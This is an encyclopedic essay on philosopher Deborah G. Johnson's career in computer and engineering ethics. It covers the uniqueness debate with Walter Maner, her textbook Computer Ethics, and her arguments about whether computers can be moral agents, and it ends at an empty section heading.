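# Deborah G. Johnson: her career from philosophy to computer ethics and AI

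## How did a philosopher come to write the first major textbook on computer ethics?

Deborah G. Johnson (born 1945) is an American philosopher who has spent most of her career teaching ethics to engineering students. She taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Virginia, where she is now professor emerita of applied ethics. Her textbook *Computer Ethics* came out in 1985 and went through four editions. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave her its *2018 Covey Award* (2018) for a long record of innovative research on computing and philosophy.

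Computer ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral questions raised by making and using computers. In the mid-1970s it had no textbook and barely had a name. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum (2000) describes the field's beginnings. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had written about the moral consequences of automatic machines around 1950, but other scholars had mostly neglected the subject since. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, had led the committee that drafted a code of ethics for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, which adopted it in 1973. Legislatures in America and Europe had started passing privacy and computer-crime laws. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, was so alarmed to see people confide in ELIZA, his program that crudely imitated a psychotherapist, that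 he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

Universities did not yet treat any of this as a subject, and many professionals saw no moral question in it. In 1977 Parker asked people from several professions to judge 47 invented cases. In one, a police clerk gives a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favour. Nine of the 33 people who analysed that case thought the disclosure raised no ethical issue. Walter Maner (1996) retells the exercise in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* and recalls that in 1976 he could hardly persuade anyone that "computer ethics" was "anything other than an oxymoron".

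### Old Dominion and the uniqueness debate

Johnson was a colleague of Maner, who coined the term "computer ethics". According to the Great Transition Initiative's *Deborah G. Johnson*, her doctorate is in philosophy, from the University of Kansas. She completed it in 1976. She held teaching or research positions at Kansas, at Monteith College (part of Wayne State University) and at Princeton, and in the later 1970s she was in the philosophy department at Old Dominion University in Virginia. She came to computing through an argument. In *Engineers are Not Just Building Things, They are Building Society*, she later told Myrseth that philosophers think in terms of arguments, and she counted that training as one of the things she brought to engineering ethics.

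Bynum tells the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer and Information Ethics*. In 1976 Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion and noticed that cases often became more complicated, or changed in kind, when computers were involved. He thought some of the problems were wholly new. He proposed a separate field for ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology", and built an experimental course around it. Johnson took an interest because she thought the word "created" was wrong, and the two began working through cases that supposedly had no precedent. She agreed that computers gave old problems "a new twist", but denied that they produced entirely new moral problems. Other scholars later joined the dispute, which became known as the uniqueness debate.

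Maner set out his side in detail in a 1995 conference address. He considers a problem unique to computing if computers play an essential part in it, it depends on a property that only computers have, and it would not have arisen without them. He also allows a weaker version of the last condition, in which the problem might have arisen without computers, but not in its present, highly altered form. His evidence is that analogies for such problems fail. A satisfactory analogy must involve a machine other than a computer and let people apply their moral intuitions about the familiar case to the unfamiliar one.

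One of Maner's examples shows how strict this test is. On 19 September 1989, a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C. collapsed because it stored the number of days since 1 January 1900 in a 16-bit word, which could hold no number above 32,767. That day the count reached 32,768. A car's odometer also overflows and rolls back to zero, but the engine and brakes keep working, so Maner rejects the comparison. He looks for a machine without a computer in which one overflowing counter brings down everything else, and finds none.

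Software ownership is a better topic for comparing the two positions, because both of them worked through it. The third edition of *Computer Ethics* (Johnson, 2001) opens with a scenario in which John lends Mary a program for choosing stocks, and Mary copies it and returns the original. What, if anything, has Mary done wrong?

Maner begins with the fact that Mary's digital copy matches the original bit for bit, so she gets everything John has and nobody loses anything. An administrator at Brown University had reportedly called software piracy ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting. Maner calls this a mistake, because it matters morally whether the victim loses the goods. He also rejects an analogy with photocopying, because photocopies are imperfect and get worse with each generation. He concludes that, without a good analogy, people have to find new values and principles for the case.

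Johnson agrees that software was not quite like anything people had tried to own before. Copyright, patent and trade secrecy law already existed, but lawyers could not simply apply them because nobody had settled what a program was. It might be the expression of an idea, which copyright seemed to fit, or a process that changes the internal state of a machine. It might also be a series of mental steps that a person could in principle think through, in which case perhaps nobody should own it. Courts and legislators had to choose, and their choices partly determined what software is. Johnson still calls software ownership a new species of an old genus, because the dispute was about property, and people have fought for centuries over who controls valuable things.

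Johnson replies directly that Maner confuses a unique technology with a unique moral situation. She takes up another of his examples, the duty to make computers accessible to disabled people. Maner derives this duty from the computer's universal adaptability, which bicycles and elevators lack. Johnson accepts that the duty may well exist but finds nothing new in its moral basis, which is the obligation to help people in need and the value of their autonomy. One could similarly argue that the power of vaccines creates a duty to distribute them.

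Johnson seems to have the stronger argument about software. Maner's test allows only analogies with machines, which excludes the most natural comparison, a person who memorises a poem or copies out a tune. That person also takes something without depriving its author of it, and copyright law dealt with such copying long before there were computers. Nor do any of Maner's eight examples end in a new moral value. Any duties they end in are familiar ones, such as testing one's work properly or not stealing, applied in unusual conditions.

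Her own position has a weakness, though. She argues that people could not recognise an issue as ethical unless it connected with a concept they already had, such as harm or privacy. If creatures from outer space behaved strangely among us, we would have no grounds for calling their behaviour immoral until it looked like lying, for example, or killed someone. She may be right, but then Maner's view is ruled out by definition, whatever the facts about computers, because a broad enough genus can include any species. Her argument also leaves open the question that matters in practice, which is how far the old concepts have to stretch.

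Johnson moved some way towards him on that question. In 1985 she wrote of "new versions of standard moral problems". In a 1991 article, which Elon University quotes in its collection of early predictions about the internet, she wrote that making policy for computers means, at least in part, "extending, modifying, or adapting" existing rules. By 2001 she was criticising what she called the traditionalist account, which applies old norms to new cases. She objected that this account makes the work sound mechanical and risks reproducing old arrangements where the technology allows better ones. Many early programmers had seen that software could be available to everybody, since copying it cost the original developer nothing, and simply extending property law would miss that chance.

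By then she could also explain the "twist." Computers change what she calls the instrumentation of human action, meaning the physical events that occur when someone acts. A person alone in a room can now release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives by moving their fingers over a keyboard. The same finger movements could not have done that before. Shopping has changed less dramatically. Paying cash over a counter once left little trace, but now a purchase can add a line to a lasting profile of the customer. Traditional norms fit badly because they were based on a world with different instruments. Johnson therefore came to accept that computers had raised new specific questions, some of which strained the ordinary moral categories, but she never accepted that these questions called for a new ethical theory. Maner had also narrowed his position. In 1980 he had thought that problems which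 computers merely aggravate deserved special status, but by 1995 he no longer did. His weaker claim, that computers transform some issues enough to justify separate study, seems to differ little from her idea of a new species.

### Rensselaer, and a second account of how she began

A reporter retold Johnson's own account in The Chautauquan Daily's 2020 profile *University of Virginia professor Deborah G. Johnson to talk on deepfakes*. In that account, she began researching and teaching the ethics of technology in the early 1980s at Rensselaer, a technical university in New York State. Most of the students in her philosophy classes were engineers. Computing was a hot topic, so she worked it into her lessons to hold their interest. She noticed moral problems that nobody was addressing and built her research around them. The profile does not mention Maner or Old Dominion.

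Both accounts can be true. Bynum traces Johnson's interest to the late 1970s, when she and a colleague argued over cases, while the newspaper describes when she began working on the subject with students and a research programme. The newspaper's suggestion that she first noticed the problems at Rensselaer is harder to reconcile with Bynum's account, in which she had already been disputing their nature for several years. The newspaper piece was a short preview of a lecture, so it may simply have compressed the story.

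Neither source is ideal. Bynum attended one of Maner's workshops in 1978 and later helped him publish his teaching materials, so he knew the people involved, and his history naturally begins with Maner. Maner's own brief note on the origins of the field credits Bynum and leaves Johnson out. The newspaper account is a reporter's paraphrase of what Johnson said some forty years after the events. Most likely, she found the philosophical question at Old Dominion and later, at Rensselaer, a reason to devote her career to it. Her paper "Educating Toward Ethical Responsibility" appeared early in her Rensselaer years, in a 1982 volume on ethics and the management of computer technology.

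### The textbook and its editions

At Rensselaer she won a grant to prepare teaching modules on computer ethics. The modules went well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and she turned them into *Computer Ethics*. The book had 110 pages of main text, on topics including software ownership, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power.

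Whether Johnson's book was the first textbook depends a little on what one counts. Maner's *Starter Kit*, which a small press published in 1980, came earlier, but it was a guide for teachers, with sample course descriptions and advice on running a class. Bynum calls Johnson's the first *major* textbook, and says it quickly became the main text in university courses across the English-speaking world and set the field's research agenda for about a decade. Other readers support his assessment. Mitcham (1995), in *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, judged the second edition the "best available general textbook". The University of Virginia (2009), her employer, also called the book highly regarded. Keith Miller, a specialist in software testing, kept running into the question of how good is good enough, which he could not answer with statistics. He heard about Johnson's book, wrote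 to her and became a "disciple", as he put it in SIGCAS's *Outstanding Service Award (2006)*, an interview for the ACM's group on computers and society.

One of her two other publications that year was an article, "Should Computer Programs Be Owned?", in a special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy*. The issue's lead piece, "What Is Computer Ethics?" (Moor, 1985), gave a rival account of the field. James Moor held that computers let people do things they could never do before, often with no policy to guide them, and that computer ethics should fill these "policy vacuums". Johnson later adopted much of his account.

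The other was an anthology, *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*, which she edited with the philosopher John Snapper. A former philosophy professor who taught from it in 1986 describes its contents in Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*. The first of its five parts consists mostly of computing societies' codes of conduct. The others cover responsibility (largely legal liability), privacy and security, computers and power, and software as property. The part on software includes a court ruling against Franklin, which had copied Apple's operating system so closely that an Apple engineer's name was still in the code. Mitcham called the anthology an important first collection, already out of print by 1995. Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum replaced it that year with a much larger one of 67 articles.

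Johnson expanded *Computer Ethics* as the technology developed. The 1994 edition had 181 pages, and its preface included "a call to arms" for more writing on the subject. In the later editions, Johnson added hacking, computer technology for disabled people, and ethics on the internet. The 2001 edition contains the full account of new species and instrumentation, along with cases on data mining and on a Michigan student who was arrested after posting violent fantasies about a classmate online.

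The fourth edition, published in 2009 with Miller as a new contributor, changed the approach more than the topics. In the opening chapter, *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, Johnson and Miller treat Moor's view as the field's "standard account" and then revise it with ideas from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how society and technology shape each other. They ask students to give up the ideas that technology develops independently of society and that it is morally neutral. They also ask students to think of a technology as a sociotechnical system, made up of the device and the people, organisations and rules that make it work, rather than as a mere object. The new cases included Facebook's practice of announcing members' purchases to their friends, and a nursing home that wants to put a tracking chip under the skin of a woman with Alzheimer's disease.

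### Would computer ethics disappear?

By the time of the third edition, Johnson had suggested that the subject might not last. In a 1999 keynote address in Rome, she described a future in which "computer ethics as such disappears". She said it would have become ordinary ethics, and ordinary ethics would have become computer ethics.

Bynum reads this as an extension of her earlier position in the uniqueness debate. If computers only ever produce new species of familiar problems, then familiar theories will be enough to address them, and a separate branch of philosophy is unnecessary. He contrasts her with Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska, who predicted in 1995 that the computer revolution would bring a revolution in ethics, with computer ethics growing into a global ethics that would supplant the systems of Kant and Bentham. A year later, in *Computer ethics*, Bynum (2001) called Johnson's idea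 a "speculation", which is probably a fair description.

Johnson's account of instrumentation in her 2001 textbook makes the idea easier to accept. She argues that moral thinking always presupposes some set of tools, even if philosophers rarely mention them. It would follow that computers stand out only while they are unfamiliar. Once most letters, purchases and medical records pass through them, anyone who writes about privacy or property is also writing about computers. Maner had closed his 1995 address with a related puzzle from Donald Gotterbarn, a specialist in professional ethics: why should there be computer ethics when nobody teaches printing-press ethics or locomotive ethics, even though those inventions also changed the world? Maner answered that computers really are different. Johnson's prediction implies that this answer may not be needed in the long run, though the question still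 appeared in the first chapter of her 2009 edition.

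## What did she do at Rensselaer, Georgia Tech and Virginia, and in her profession?

Johnson published all four editions of *Computer Ethics* while teaching at technical universities or in an engineering school. For much of that time she also ran departments and programmes.

### From Rensselaer to Bergen

At Rensselaer she was a professor of philosophy in the Department of Science and Technology Studies. She was associate dean of the School of Humanities and Social Sciences from 1990 to 1992, and she chaired her department from 1996 to 1998. Between those two jobs, in 1992–93, she was a visiting professor in Princeton's Department of Civil Engineering and Operations Research. According to a short biography from the broadcaster WGBH, she worked there on ethics and computer decision models, in a project of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research.

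In 1998 she moved to the School of Public Policy at Georgia Tech, where she directed the master's degree in public policy and a Program in Philosophy, Science, and Technology. In 2001 the University of Virginia's engineering school appointed her Anne Shirley Carter Olsson Professor of Applied Ethics, and she held that chair until she retired. She also headed her department, then called Science, Technology, and Society and now Engineering and Society, from 2003 to 2012.

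Johnson retired from teaching in 2016. From 2016 to 2020 she was an adjunct professor at the University of Bergen in Norway, in a project called ViSmedia, which studied the use of visual surveillance technologies in the news media. ViSmedia's *Prestigious Award to Deborah G. Johnson* gives her Norwegian title, Professor II, and announces a talk for March 2018 on automating empathy in robots. While there, she also wrote a chapter with Astrid Gynnild on whether drone journalism amounts to transparency or surveillance, and another on immersive journalism.

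Johnson, then in her mid-seventies, returned to her old department at Virginia as interim chair after its chair stepped down in June 2021. Rosalyn Berne replaced her in 2022, McManamay reported in the engineering school's announcement. Berne also succeeded her in the Olsson chair.

### Teaching engineers

Most of Johnson's students had not come to university to study philosophy. The WGBH biography lists courses on ethical theory, engineering ethics, values and policy, and the ethics of information technology. At Virginia she also taught communication skills, according to the University of Virginia. Her department taught both ethics and communication because the school included them, along with the study of technology and society, in the engineering curriculum. Berne told McManamay that this made the school unusual, though as the new department chair she could be expected to take some pride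 in it.

Johnson kept meeting the same three assumptions in engineering students, which she listed for Myrseth: technology is value-neutral, technical knowledge is objective and so society and politics cannot shape it, and engineers cannot be responsible for how people use technology. Anyone who believes all three has little reason to take a course in engineering ethics, because if a database is neutral and somebody else is responsible for how it is used, the engineer's only duties are to be honest and to do competent work.

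Johnson came to think that moral theory alone, such as arguments about what makes someone responsible for a foreseeable harm, was not enough to answer these assumptions. She now thinks engineers can take responsibility for the social effects of their work only if they understand how technology and society affect each other, and she turned to STS for that understanding. Her two books on engineering ethics, published almost thirty years apart, show how much this changed her approach.

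### From professional autonomy to building society

The first was a reader, *Ethical Issues in Engineering* (1991). The Encyclopedia.com entry *Engineering Ethics* lists two anthologies on the subject from 1983 and hers as the next, so Johnson was not a pioneer here as she had been in computer ethics.

Johnson told Myrseth that when she put the book together, she was trying to sort out engineering as a profession. Engineers thought of themselves as professionals, yet most were employees who took orders, sometimes from non-engineers. She saw this as the field's overarching problem, which led to others, such as when to blow the whistle on an employer. She thought the solution might be stronger professionalism, with more autonomy for individual engineers and their professional organisations. So she organised the book around an engineer's relationships with employers, clients and society.

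If an engineer thinks a part is unsafe but the manager wants to ship it anyway, more autonomy would help, because the engineer already sees the moral problem and lacks only the standing to act on it. Autonomy would help much less if an engineer designs a system that shuts some people out and never notices that there was a choice to make. The 1991 approach has little to offer in this second case, where STS is most useful.

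Johnson had already chaired an STS department at Rensselaer, but the influence of STS on her work is clearest in what she published at Virginia. In 2008 she and Jameson Wetmore, who had worked with her there as a postdoctoral researcher, contributed a chapter called "STS and Ethics" to the field's standard handbook. They also edited an anthology for MIT Press, *Technology and Society: Building Our Sociotechnical Future* (second edition 2021), which includes pieces by the physicist Freeman Dyson, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the sociologist Bruno Latour. The fourth edition of *Computer Ethics*, which has a chapter on sociotechnical systems, appeared in the same period.

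In Virginia Magazine's *Required Reading* (2009), she described two of the works she valued most. One was Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Winner claimed that Robert Moses, who designed the bridges of Long Island in the 1920s, deliberately made them too low for public buses, so that poor people from the city, who depended on buses, could not reach the beaches and the coast remained a place for the wealthy. Johnson noted that other scholars dispute this story. She thought that once readers had the idea they would see it elsewhere, such as in sidewalks that discriminate against disabled people and scissors that discriminate against left-handed people. These are probably better examples than the bridges for teaching engineers, because they do not depend on what Moses intended and they show that a design can exclude people even if nobody meant it to.

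The other was Wiebe Bijker's *Of Bicycles, Bakelite, and Bulbs*, which she recommended to counter the belief that technology develops in a logical or natural way. Some people wanted bicycles for sport and others for leisure or transport, and women wanted bicycles that would suit their clothes. Makers tried many designs and abandoned most of them. The standard bicycle came out of a struggle among all these groups, which included many people who were not engineers. Johnson's political conclusion was that the public can do much more to influence technology than buy it or not buy it, though people tend to assume otherwise.

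Winner's essay counts against the students' assumption that technology is neutral, and Bijker's history counts against their assumption that technical development is immune to social influence. But Bijker's history also makes their third assumption harder to dismiss, because if so many groups shaped the bicycle, it is less clear why engineers in particular should answer for how it turned out.

### Engineering ethics as a series of debates

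Johnson took up that question in *Engineering Ethics: Contemporary and Enduring Debates*, which Yale University Press published in 2020. She had planned it as a retirement project that would hold everything she had figured out about the subject. She expected it to be easy to write, but it took much longer than she had thought. ViSmedia's *New Book on Engineering Ethics* summarises the book's main claim that engineering is a social endeavour as well as a technical one. Johnson told Myrseth that engineers are "building society and social relationships", so ethics is not a separate part of the job. In her view, engineers should ask what sort of world they want to build, and not leave decisions about technology to the people who pay for it or use it.

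Johnson organised each chapter around a debate, such as whether engineering needs a code of ethics, whether whistleblowers are heroes or traitors, or whether autonomous cars will ever be safe enough. She had always used arguments in class to focus students' attention and make them think rigorously. She does not expect readers to pick a side by the end of each chapter. She claims that people who work through a debate notice more aspects of a topic than they would by forming an opinion on their own, and often arrive at a position that combines points from both sides.

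In the chapter on social justice, for example, Johnson considers whether promoting it is part of engineers' social responsibility. A serious argument against this is that engineering projects involve many people with different expertise, working in hierarchies, and an individual engineer may control only a small part of the work. It seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a result they could not have brought about or prevented alone. But if everybody involved can say this, nobody is responsible for anything a large organisation builds. Johnson concludes that although engineers are often only one actor among many, this does not absolve them, and they should do whatever they can in their professional roles to make the world better.

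That seems right, but much depends on "whatever they can". An engineer whose employer tolerates no objections can do very little, and STS does not change that. The problem of 1991 therefore still limits what the later book can reasonably ask of people. Johnson seems to accept this, since she told Myrseth that the older issues were still important and prominent in the new book. She had added to her earlier view more than she had replaced it.

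The debates may or may not change how engineers work. Myrseth interviewed Johnson in the middle of the pandemic, when the book had been out for only a few months, and Johnson said she had no sense yet of how readers had responded.

### Codes, workshops and journals

Her earlier interest in professionalism also led her to work on codes of ethics. In October 1992 the ACM adopted a new code to replace the one Donn Parker's committee drafted twenty years before. The code (ACM 1992) consists of 24 imperatives, each phrased as a statement of personal responsibility. The first section covers general ethical considerations, the second covers professional conduct, and the third is for people in leadership roles.

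The following year, Johnson, Ronald Anderson, Donald Gotterbarn and Judith Perrolle explained the code to the ACM's members in *Using the new ACM code of ethics in decision making*. The article begins with what professional associations had traditionally wanted from a code. They wanted to establish their occupation as a profession, or to regulate their members and so persuade the public that the profession could be left to govern itself. Self-regulation needs some way of deterring bad conduct, and the usual solution was a code and an ethics review board. Kremer, in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, notes for a software engineering course at the University of Calgary, relays the article's next point, that such codes tended to list violations and threaten sanctions.

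According to Brinkman, Gotterbarn and colleagues (2016) in *Making a Positive Impact*, the ACM's 1992 code replaced specific rules, some of which had required members to follow particular technologies, with aspirations based on broad ethical principles. The code's main function was no longer to monitor members, and the emphasis moved to education and help with ethical decisions. Gotterbarn also co-wrote the 1993 article, so this is partly an insider's account. The code was still in force when Brinkman and colleagues wrote, 24 years after its adoption.

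Broad principles last longer than technical rules but are harder to apply. A member told to avoid harm may still not know how that applies to a particular piece of software, so the new code needed an article on how to use it. The article is evidence that she helped to explain the code, but not that she drafted it.

She also prepared undergraduate faculty to teach courses, or parts of courses, on ethical and professional issues in computing, in workshops the NSF funded in 1994 and 1995. *Computers, Ethics & Social Values*, the large reader she edited with Helen Nissenbaum, came out in 1995. Workshop participants could then assign it alongside her textbook, which probably helped computer scientists with no training in philosophy.

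At Virginia she co-edited *Ethics and Information Technology*, an international Springer journal on the ethical, political and social issues that information technology raises. She told the University of Virginia (2009) that specialists in different countries "think somewhat differently about these issues", and she thought it important to hear from them because the technology was global. She also edited *Women, Gender, and Technology* (2006) with Mary Frank Fox and Sue Rosser, and in 2010 published a piece on what would make a technology feminist. By early 2018 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy credited her with seven books and over 80 shorter pieces.

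### Offices and awards

The same announcement lists the offices she had held. She had been president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology and of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT). She had also served as treasurer of SIGCAS (the ACM's group on computers and society), chaired the American Philosophical Association's committee on computers and philosophy, and sat on the executive board of the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics. The Society for Philosophy and Technology's *SPT History* dates her presidency there to 1999. Winner had been its president ten years earlier.

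Four of her seven main honours came from organisations in which she held office at some point. That is hard to avoid in a small field, where researchers also run the societies, but it makes the honours better evidence of what her colleagues thought of her than of any effect on working engineers. The Sterling Olmsted Award is a useful addition because it came from engineering educators.

- 2000: SIGCAS gave her its Making a Difference Award. According to SIGCAS, the award goes to people whose vision and achievements shape the interaction of computers and society. The winners on its website go back only to 2001, but the announcement of her Covey Award and the WGBH biography both give 2000 as the year of hers.
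- 2001: The Liberal Education Division of the American Society for Engineering Education gave her the Sterling Olmsted Award. This is the division's highest award, as Purdue University's *Pawley Receives 2020 Sterling Olmsted Award* (2020) explains, and it honours work on the teaching of liberal arts to engineers.
- 2004: The American Philosophical Association gave her the Barwise Prize, for significant and sustained contributions to philosophy and computing. Logic List's *Luciano Floridi receives APA Barwise Prize in Philosophy and Computing* names Daniel Dennett as the winner the year before and Hubert Dreyfus as the winner the year after.
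- 2009: Linköping University in Sweden gave her an honorary doctorate for her contributions to information and computer ethics. She had helped to introduce the subject to Sweden as a featured speaker at a conference there in 1997, and had worked with the university ever since.
- 2015: INSEIT gave her its Weizenbaum Award, named after the creator of ELIZA, for what INSEIT's *Deborah Johnson is the 2015 recipient of the Weizenbaum Award* (2015) calls her "life-long contributions" to the field. The society makes this award every two years.
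- 2018: The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave her the Covey Award, which is for senior scholars. She could not attend the ceremony in Warsaw and sent a letter of acceptance. IACAP's *The Covey Award* shows that Nissenbaum received it three years later.
- 2021: The Society for Philosophy and Technology gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award for her contribution to computer and engineering ethics. The award prompted a volume of essays on her work, which Noorman and Verdicchio (2025), in *Editors’ Introduction*, present as a way of bringing the lessons of computer ethics to scholars in other disciplines.

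## How did she come to ask whether a computer can be a moral agent, and what did she answer?

Johnson started with the more practical question of whether designers are responsible for all the uses of the systems they create. During her year at Princeton she worked with John Mulvey, a specialist in operations research, the mathematics of making good decisions. They studied computer decision systems, which recommend a choice to people or make it for them, and wrote a technical report on responsibility and bias in 1993. Two years later the ACM's magazine published their article *Accountability and computer decision systems*, with the question about designers printed under the title.

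Johnson and Mulvey (1995) analyse a short, invented scenario in two ways. They first ask what responsibility means and how norms affect the way people assign it. Then they look at the people involved, their relationships, and the responsibilities that come with each role. In the summary that Elon University quotes, they conclude that designers should set out standards of behaviour as part of becoming a profession. They expected this to create accountability, a practice in which some people must explain their conduct to others and answer for it.

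Blame often depends on standards. If an accountant's advice ruins a client, a court can compare it with what competent accountants do. Without similar standards for decision systems, the designer can say that the user should have known better, and the user can say that the computer made the decision.

The user's excuse makes sense only if a computer can be responsible for a decision. By the early 2000s several philosophers were writing about "artificial moral agents", and some of them meant more than a machine that carries out tasks for people. Johnson took up the subject with Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware. In 2005 they wrote an unpublished manuscript with a list of conditions that she used as the basis for her own answer a year later.

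### The condition that computers fail

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson objects to how both sides had framed the dispute. One side held that computers are, or could become, moral agents, meaning beings that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. The other held that morality applies only to the people who use computers. She thinks both are wrong and argues that computers are, in the words of her subtitle, "Moral entities but not moral agents".

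She measures computers against what she calls the traditional account of moral agency. On this account, behaviour counts as an action, and so as a fit subject for moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward, bodily event: the agent does something.
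3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, meaning a being that others can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions without much difficulty. One of her examples is a computer sending a signal that turns off a life-support machine. Sending the signal is an outward event, a change inside the computer caused it, it has an effect, and the effect is on a moral patient, someone who can be harmed or helped.

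That leaves the first condition, which requires both mental states and an intending to act. Johnson denies that computers have mental states, but she puts more weight on the intending to act. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and can see a gun. John picks it up and shoots, while Jack does nothing. According to Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. This freedom is why it makes sense to hold him responsible for shooting, as it would not for a sneeze. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but believes that morality would be incoherent without it.

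Neural networks can also be unpredictable, because they can learn to behave in ways their programmers do not understand. Johnson accepts that such systems may be non-deterministic, and even "free" in some sense. But she says that people and computers have very different bodies, and that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's non-determinism resembles ours in the way that matters morally.

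### Why computers still belong in morality

Philosophers had traditionally grouped machines with rocks and rivers, as things that behave from necessity and so have no moral character. Johnson thinks this overlooks that a machine, unlike a river, behaves as it does because somebody chose to make it that way. She says that artifacts therefore have intentionality, meaning that they are directed at something. For example, a search engine's designer made it to turn typed words into a list of results, and it does nothing until a user with some purpose types the words.

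Three kinds of intentionality are therefore at work whenever somebody acts with a computer: the designer's, the artifact's and the user's. Johnson first applies this to a landmine. Soldiers bury one during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. The designer made the mine explode under enough pressure from any source. The mine stayed ready to explode long after everyone had left. The soldiers, who are the users, buried it in that particular field for military reasons. None of these people meant to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off.

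This is why Johnson calls the mine, like a computer, a moral entity. The way it works makes a moral difference of its own, which someone who looks only at the soldiers' conduct will miss. If the designer had made the mine disarm itself after a year, the child would have lived, even with the same soldiers and the same battle.

Johnson then asks whether learning changes anything. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one. The program learns which technique works best on each kind of machine, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly what it does. She answers that the case has the same structure as the landmine, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn". Some philosophers would see a responsibility gap here, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly answer for it. Johnson instead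 holds the designer and the user responsible for taking a risk with something they did not fully understand.

She thinks all three parts of the triad should be morally evaluated, but the 2006 paper gives no method for deciding whether the designer of the worm program is more to blame than the person who launched it. The 1995 approach, which considers roles and professional standards, seems more useful for that.

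### Floridi and Sanders

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, both at Oxford, had already set the traditional account aside. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that a moral agent needs three abilities but does not need free will, mental states or responsibility. It must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, which for them means that it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

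Whether a system has these abilities depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A spam filter might react to each message, update itself overnight and revise its rules when people correct it. An office worker who sees only the inbox could well describe it as interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A programmer who reads the code sees a fixed learning procedure and might deny that the filter is adaptable.

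Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil without referring to a mind. An observer sets a threshold on the features visible at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. They call this "mind-less morality" and think it works especially well for software, where the features are numbers.

Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts their comparison to dogs. A dog can wreck a room or rescue somebody from rubble, and its owner can correct it, but few people would hold it morally responsible. In the same way, people can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. They see an advantage in this, because investigators would no longer have to find a guilty human when a system was too complex for anyone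 to have controlled.

Johnson and Miller (2008) replied to them in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. According to Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, their main objection is to the "untethering" of computers from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them. Johnson had laid the basis for this objection in 2006. She agreed that the word "computer" is already an abstraction, because it picks out a device from the sociotechnical system around it, but she denied that every level of abstraction is relevant to moral agency. A level that separates a machine's behaviour from its designers and users leaves out the facts that matter most to a moral inquiry. The office worker's view of the spam filter, for example, leaves out the people who decided how many genuine messages they were willing to lose.

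Floridi and Sanders could answer that Johnson has chosen a different level of abstraction. When she says that a program learns only as somebody programmed it to learn, she is taking the programmer's view. That seems correct, but it does not weaken her argument much, because she can defend the choice by its purpose. Deleting a harmful program may stop the harm, but somebody has to decide to delete it, and deleting it does not explain why the program was running or settle who should compensate the victims.

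Some of the disagreement is also about words. Johnson could accept that many systems are moral agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense, which does not include responsibility, and still deny that any are in hers. What Floridi and Sanders call accountability also differs from what she and Mulvey meant by it, since a deleted program does not give an account of itself to anybody. The remaining practical disagreement is whether people should look first at the machine or at its makers when something goes wrong.

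Miller pursued the designer's side of this in a second article that year, with Frances Grodzinsky and Marty Wolf. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human agents. Miller and his colleagues also considered the hard case of a program that rewrites itself, and thought it could not become so autonomous that its original designer was no longer responsible for what it does.

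### Computers as surrogates

In her other 2008 publication on the subject, *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson was more open to treating computers as agents. She and her co-author, Powers, point out that the debate had concentrated on agents who pursue their own desires within moral limits. Lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers are a different kind of agent, whose job is to pursue a client's interests. Johnson and Powers call this surrogate agency and propose it as a better model for computers. Powers later gave tax-preparation software and search engines as examples.

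In their outline of the argument, Johnson and Powers note that a broker and a program both work towards an outcome that somebody else wants. Both depend on information from that person and have to stay within certain limits. A broker with out-of-date instructions can do a client a lot of damage, as can a program with out-of-date data.

But a human surrogate is often responsible for collecting and updating the information, whereas a program's information depends on how somebody wrote the program and what the user enters. Human surrogates also have a personal interest in doing the job properly. The most important difference is that clients can sue a lawyer whose work falls below an accepted standard of diligence, but they cannot sue tax software, only the company behind it. A lawyer can also refuse an improper instruction and resign. The comparison therefore describes fairly well what computers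 do for people, but it does not make computers responsible in anything like the way a lawyer is.

Because of the legal difference, Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting the agents into operation. Johnson and Mulvey had recommended something similar to designers in 1995.

They say that they want "to reveal the moral agency of computers", which is a little confusing because Johnson had apparently just denied in the 2006 paper that computers have it. Powers later explained that neither this chapter nor an earlier joint paper claimed that computers are genuine moral agents. The phrase is also partly compatible with Johnson's 2006 position, since she had called computers "components" of human moral agency and denied only that they are moral agents by themselves.

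### Does the argument rule out every future computer?

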